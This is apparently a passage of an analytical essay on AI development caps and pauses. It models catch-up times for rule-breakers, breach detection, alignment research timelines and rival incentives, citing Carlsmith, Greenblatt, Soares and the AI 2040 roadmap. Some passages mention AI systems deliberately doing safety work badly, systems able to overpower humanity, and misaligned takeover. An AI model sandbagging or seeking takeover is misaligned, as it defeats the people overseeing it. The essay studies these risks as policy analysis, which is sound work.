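Dickens worries that with human-level AI, research that once needed a team of people with doctorates might need only one person in a garage with the latest model, who would be harder to find than a team. He also expects AI to be better at capabilities research than at safety research, because capability gains are easier to measure and AI tends to do best on tasks with measurable results.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, estimates how soon a rule-breaker could catch up with a leading developer that has paused. He assumes that the compute needed for a given level of performance keeps halving about every eight months. A rule-breaker with 10% of the leader's compute would then catch up in a little over two years, and one with 1% in about four and a half. He adds that research could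 slow during a pause, or speed up if AI systems did it.

The next table uses the idea production function to show roughly how much that matters. λ and β stay at 0.6, and A triples every year before the cap. The table assumes that the rule-breaker starts with the same methods as the leader and does not share its new discoveries.

| Rule-breaker's research effort, compared with the whole field before the cap | Time to catch up with 10% of the leader's compute | Time to catch up with 1% |
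|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 18 years | 90 years |
| The same | 4.5 years | 22.5 years |
| 10 times | 14 months | 5.7 years |
| 100 times | 3 months | 17 months |

A secret team of people with a tenth of the field's former effort would take decades to become a serious threat, unless it found a major new method. A team with ten times the field's former effort and a tenth of the leader's compute could catch up in little more than a year. Stolen copies of a human-level model could supply that much effort, which is why they would be so dangerous to a cap. But the copies, their experiments and the final training run would all need chips from the same small supply, so the lower rows are less likely than the upper ones.

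### Detecting a breach

Inspectors could find most of the chips because, as Carlsmith notes, the most advanced ones depend on a few companies, such as the equipment maker ASML and the manufacturer TSMC, and large data centres need a lot of electricity. Governments could also agree to build data centres where other countries could destroy them if the agreement failed. Research on algorithms leaves far fewer physical traces, although the experiments it requires make it easier to detect.

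Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that a ban on such research could work within a single country. Governments already prohibit some work on chemical and biological weapons, and he expects serious enforcement to deter most people. He is much less confident about a ban between rival countries. The United States might be able to check that China has built no new data centres, but it could hardly rule out a secret state project using chips that inspectors had missed. Becoming highly confident that no such project existed anywhere would require a degree of surveillance that he finds frightening in itself.

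How quickly inspectors must find a breach depends on who is doing the hidden research. In the first table, a field with a tenth of its former effort raises A by only 30% in a year, so finding the breach a year late would do little harm. If the hidden researchers were AI systems with ten times the field's former effort, the same delay would allow an 8.5-fold gain, so inspectors enforcing the same rules would have months instead of years.

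The leader has a further reason for restraint if some rivals advance mainly by stealing its models and methods. According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of plans by two *AI 2040* authors, slowing down would also slow those rivals, and the leader would lose almost nothing. It could slow to the pace they would manage on their own. Better security would remove this advantage but would also make it harder for rivals to obtain a human-level model.

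Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing the most dangerous AI for at least a few years, and perhaps for considerably longer. It would have to tighten its compute limits as algorithms improved. He considers secret algorithmic research a serious and possibly fatal obstacle to a pause lasting decades.

### How long alignment research might take

According to *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025), the time available for safety work depends on how many governments and companies take part. Plan A, which requires strong international cooperation, would allow about ten years. Under Plan B, the US government would secure a lead of one to three years. Under Plan C, a single leading company would use its own lead of two to nine months.

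*Diagram early handoff improve conceptual reasoning*, a post about when a company should let AI systems take charge of safety work, compares the company's lead over its rivals with the time the necessary research would take. If a rival is three months behind and the research would normally take 25 to 125 years, the company has to work 100 to 500 times as fast as normal. These figures are guesses, but the required speedup is large enough to make λ important.

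If λ is also 0.6 for alignment research, and we ignore fishing-out and serial steps, the company would need about 2,150 times the normal workforce to make progress 100 times as fast, and more than 31,000 times the workforce to make it 500 times as fast. With a ten-year cap, research would only need to go 2.5 to 12.5 times as fast, which takes 5 to 67 times the normal workforce. Because larger workforces duplicate more work, a longer cap reduces the workforce needed by a much larger factor than it increases the time.

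Adding researchers could fail to speed up work whose steps must be done in order. Soares illustrates this with an imaginary research programme of 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 can be split into separate five-year projects, which 180 researchers could finish in five years. The other 100 consist of four projects that each take 25 years, however many people join. Under a five-year cap, researchers could finish nine tenths of the work but none of the four long projects.

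Soares thinks that many researchers can easily share the work of studying how existing models behave, but not the work of finding the right concepts for understanding minds. In his reading of the history of mathematics and physics, a field often builds on slightly wrong ideas until a new generation learns the subject and sees how to replace them. If alignment needs three rounds of this, he doubts that any number of researchers could complete them in five years.

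One reader of *A note about differential technological development* objected that all its examples come from mathematics and theory, whereas engineering work is much easier to divide, as rapid technical progress in wartime shows. The reply was that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody has specified what a solution would involve. The disagreement is partly about how far alignment research has progressed. If researchers worked out the main concepts, more of the remaining work could be divided among many copies of an AI working at once.

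Soares was writing about people, and AI researchers could shorten some of these delays. If they thought ten times as fast and had nothing else to wait for, a 25-year chain of reasoning would take two and a half years. Training a new generation of them might also take months instead of decades. But their work would still need checking. The *AI 2040* roadmap predicts that, beyond a certain level, smarter systems would not produce more usable safety research, because people would have to understand the results before letting the systems continue. Capabilities research can often rely on automatic tests instead, so human review would delay alignment research more than it would delay an illegal capabilities project.

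The time needed also depends on how much safer each extra year makes the world, which Carlsmith compares with the risks of waiting. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he assumes a 0.1% annual chance that a catastrophe from other causes ends or permanently cripples civilisation. Assuming safe superintelligence would remove both risks, another year of delay is worthwhile to someone who cares mainly about civilisation's survival if it lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by at least about 0.1 percentage points. For someone who cares mainly about people alive today, the reduction must be about 1 percentage point.

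He expects this to justify a delay of at least several years, partly because researchers would solve the easiest alignment problems first. Fishing-out therefore favours a short cap, because it makes alignment research most valuable in the early years, when a cap is also most likely to hold. In a 2026 analysis that Carlsmith discusses, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today and concludes that they would generally gain from a delay of a few years at most.

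### Pausing while AI can help

*AI for AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025) makes the best-known argument for stopping near human level. Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" in which AI systems are capable enough to improve safety work radically but could not overpower humanity, given the precautions in place. He outlines a plan to reach this range, stay in it as long as possible, and use a great deal of AI labour to make the next step safer. That labour could go into alignment research, cybersecurity, forecasting and ways of verifying international agreements.

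Carlsmith argues that if governments and companies will accept only a limited delay, they should use it when AI can do the most with the time. He acknowledges the risk that someone would set the same systems to work on capabilities. A cap also stalls the feedback loop in safety research, in which better AI makes it possible to build still better AI safely, because the copies can keep working but have no more capable successors.

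He also gives reasons why the plan might fail:

- The sweet spot may not exist, because any AI good enough to transform safety research could also overpower humanity.
- It may exist but be so narrow that AI passes through it in weeks.
- Developers may be unable to get good safety work out of the systems, either because they can't judge the results or because the systems deliberately do it badly.
- AI may learn to automate capabilities research well before it can do useful alignment research.

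The last possibility would be the worst for a cap at human level, because a developer would have to stop once AI could do capabilities research and would then have no AI help with alignment. Dickens's point about measurable tasks suggests this is a real possibility. A reader of the essay added that one careful developer in the sweet spot would not be enough, since humanity's survival depends on every developer staying within the range it can handle.

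The *AI 2040* roadmap is more specific about where to stop but proposes a much shorter pause. It assumes a responsible company with a lead of one to twelve months. By default, the company should pause when its systems are capable enough to take over both AI research and safety research, even if nobody can yet trust them to do so. The company should then spend most of its lead making the systems trustworthy before handing the research over to them. The roadmap recommends stopping earlier if the company's lead is unusually large or its methods for controlling the systems fail sooner. *AI 2040* calls a takeover by misaligned AI "arguably the most likely outcome" of this plan, and recommends the plan only because the company has so little time.

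### The case for stricter limits

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubt that any such pause would produce the necessary research. According to a 2024 statement that Carlsmith quotes, they believe that people should not attempt to align advanced AI at humanity's current level of ability, and would first find ways to make people more intelligent. That could take much longer than a few years, so the limits on AI would have to be strict and long-lasting.

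The institute's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, reflects this view. It restricts research as well as training runs, so it would reduce both R and effective compute. If it cut research effort by 99% and λ were 0.6, A would rise only 1.4-fold in five years, compared with 11-fold if effort merely stopped growing. The limits on research would also apply before AI systems could supply a hundredfold workforce.

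Others reach a similar conclusion on political grounds. In *AI pause*, Katja Grace disputes the idea that society has a fixed amount of "pausing credit" that it should save for the last moment. Carlsmith partly agrees, since early restraint could give governments practice, institutions and allies for later. Dickens thinks the reward for continuing would be greatest at human level, when AI could do valuable work in most jobs, and that companies would lobby hard against stopping. He also doubts that a plan for such a moment would survive the accompanying upheaval.

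Under Plan A, only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s, even with the slowdown, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an introduction to the interview with Kokotajlo. Dickens sees a possible advantage in this. He argues that most people already dislike AI, and that widespread job losses might create more political support for a pause than companies could overcome.

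Carlsmith argues against stricter limits on the grounds that a permanent halt with no way to approve safe systems would be less likely to win support. He would also not give up AI help with alignment before anyone had seriously tried to use it. He compares a good system of restraint to a series of safety checks, one at each new level of capability, rather than a single pause after which development resumes unchanged. Ord mentions a related limit on how much capability may increase each month. Such limits would give people more time at every stage, but they would not hold AI at one level. If regulators allowed A to grow by 5% a month, it would rise 19-fold in five years.

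### Whether rivals would keep to the agreement

AI competition isn't necessarily a prisoner's dilemma, though people often describe it as one. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by breaking an agreement whatever the other side does. Carlsmith gives a counterexample in which a government believes that the chance of human extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both hold back. If the rival is racing, the government has reason to race too. But if the rival is holding back, racing would add 40 percentage points to the risk, which may outweigh any advantage from winning.

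Both restraint and racing can then be stable. Each government prefers to do what it believes the other is doing, so a false report of a secret project could be as damaging as a real project. Verification is therefore valuable even if it misses some breaches, because it gives each side a reason to believe the other. But the example requires both governments to accept that the danger is real. Carlsmith acknowledges that a government that doesn't may race whatever its rival does.

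Carlsmith fears that approving more capable systems could also shorten how long the cap holds. International inspectors would need to know how a system works before approving it, and each country would expect some of them to pass that knowledge to its rivals. Any secret project that obtained the methods could advance without having to discover them. AI systems that check a design without revealing it might help.

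### Pauses by a single company

A company can pause without waiting for an agreement, but how long the pause is useful then depends on its rivals' progress. Carlsmith distinguishes between a company that slows down while it is still ahead and one that accepts falling behind. The first can slow down only until its rivals catch up. The second can put all its effort into safety and share the results, as the *AI 2040* roadmap suggests, but rivals might not use them. *AI 2040* expresses doubt that chief executives would agree to this. Dickens expects that a company facing certain losses from stopping would be biased when judging whether it needs to stop.

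The effect of a short pause also depends on what the company stops. Suppose it halts its largest training runs for three months but lets research continue. If A is tripling every year, its methods become about 30% more efficient during the pause, and its next model gets the full benefit. If a hundredfold AI workforce spends the three months on algorithms, A rises 8.5-fold. The next model would then arrive a few months late but be a much larger advance than the company had planned.

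A pause like this can show that managers are able to stop a training run and that the company can survive the delay, but it provides little evidence about whether a cap would last. In three months, a secret team with a tenth of the field's former effort would raise A by only about 7%, too little for outsiders to notice in the performance of its models. The same team would need 18 years to make up for having a tenth of the leader's compute, or 14 months if AI systems increased its effort a hundredfold.
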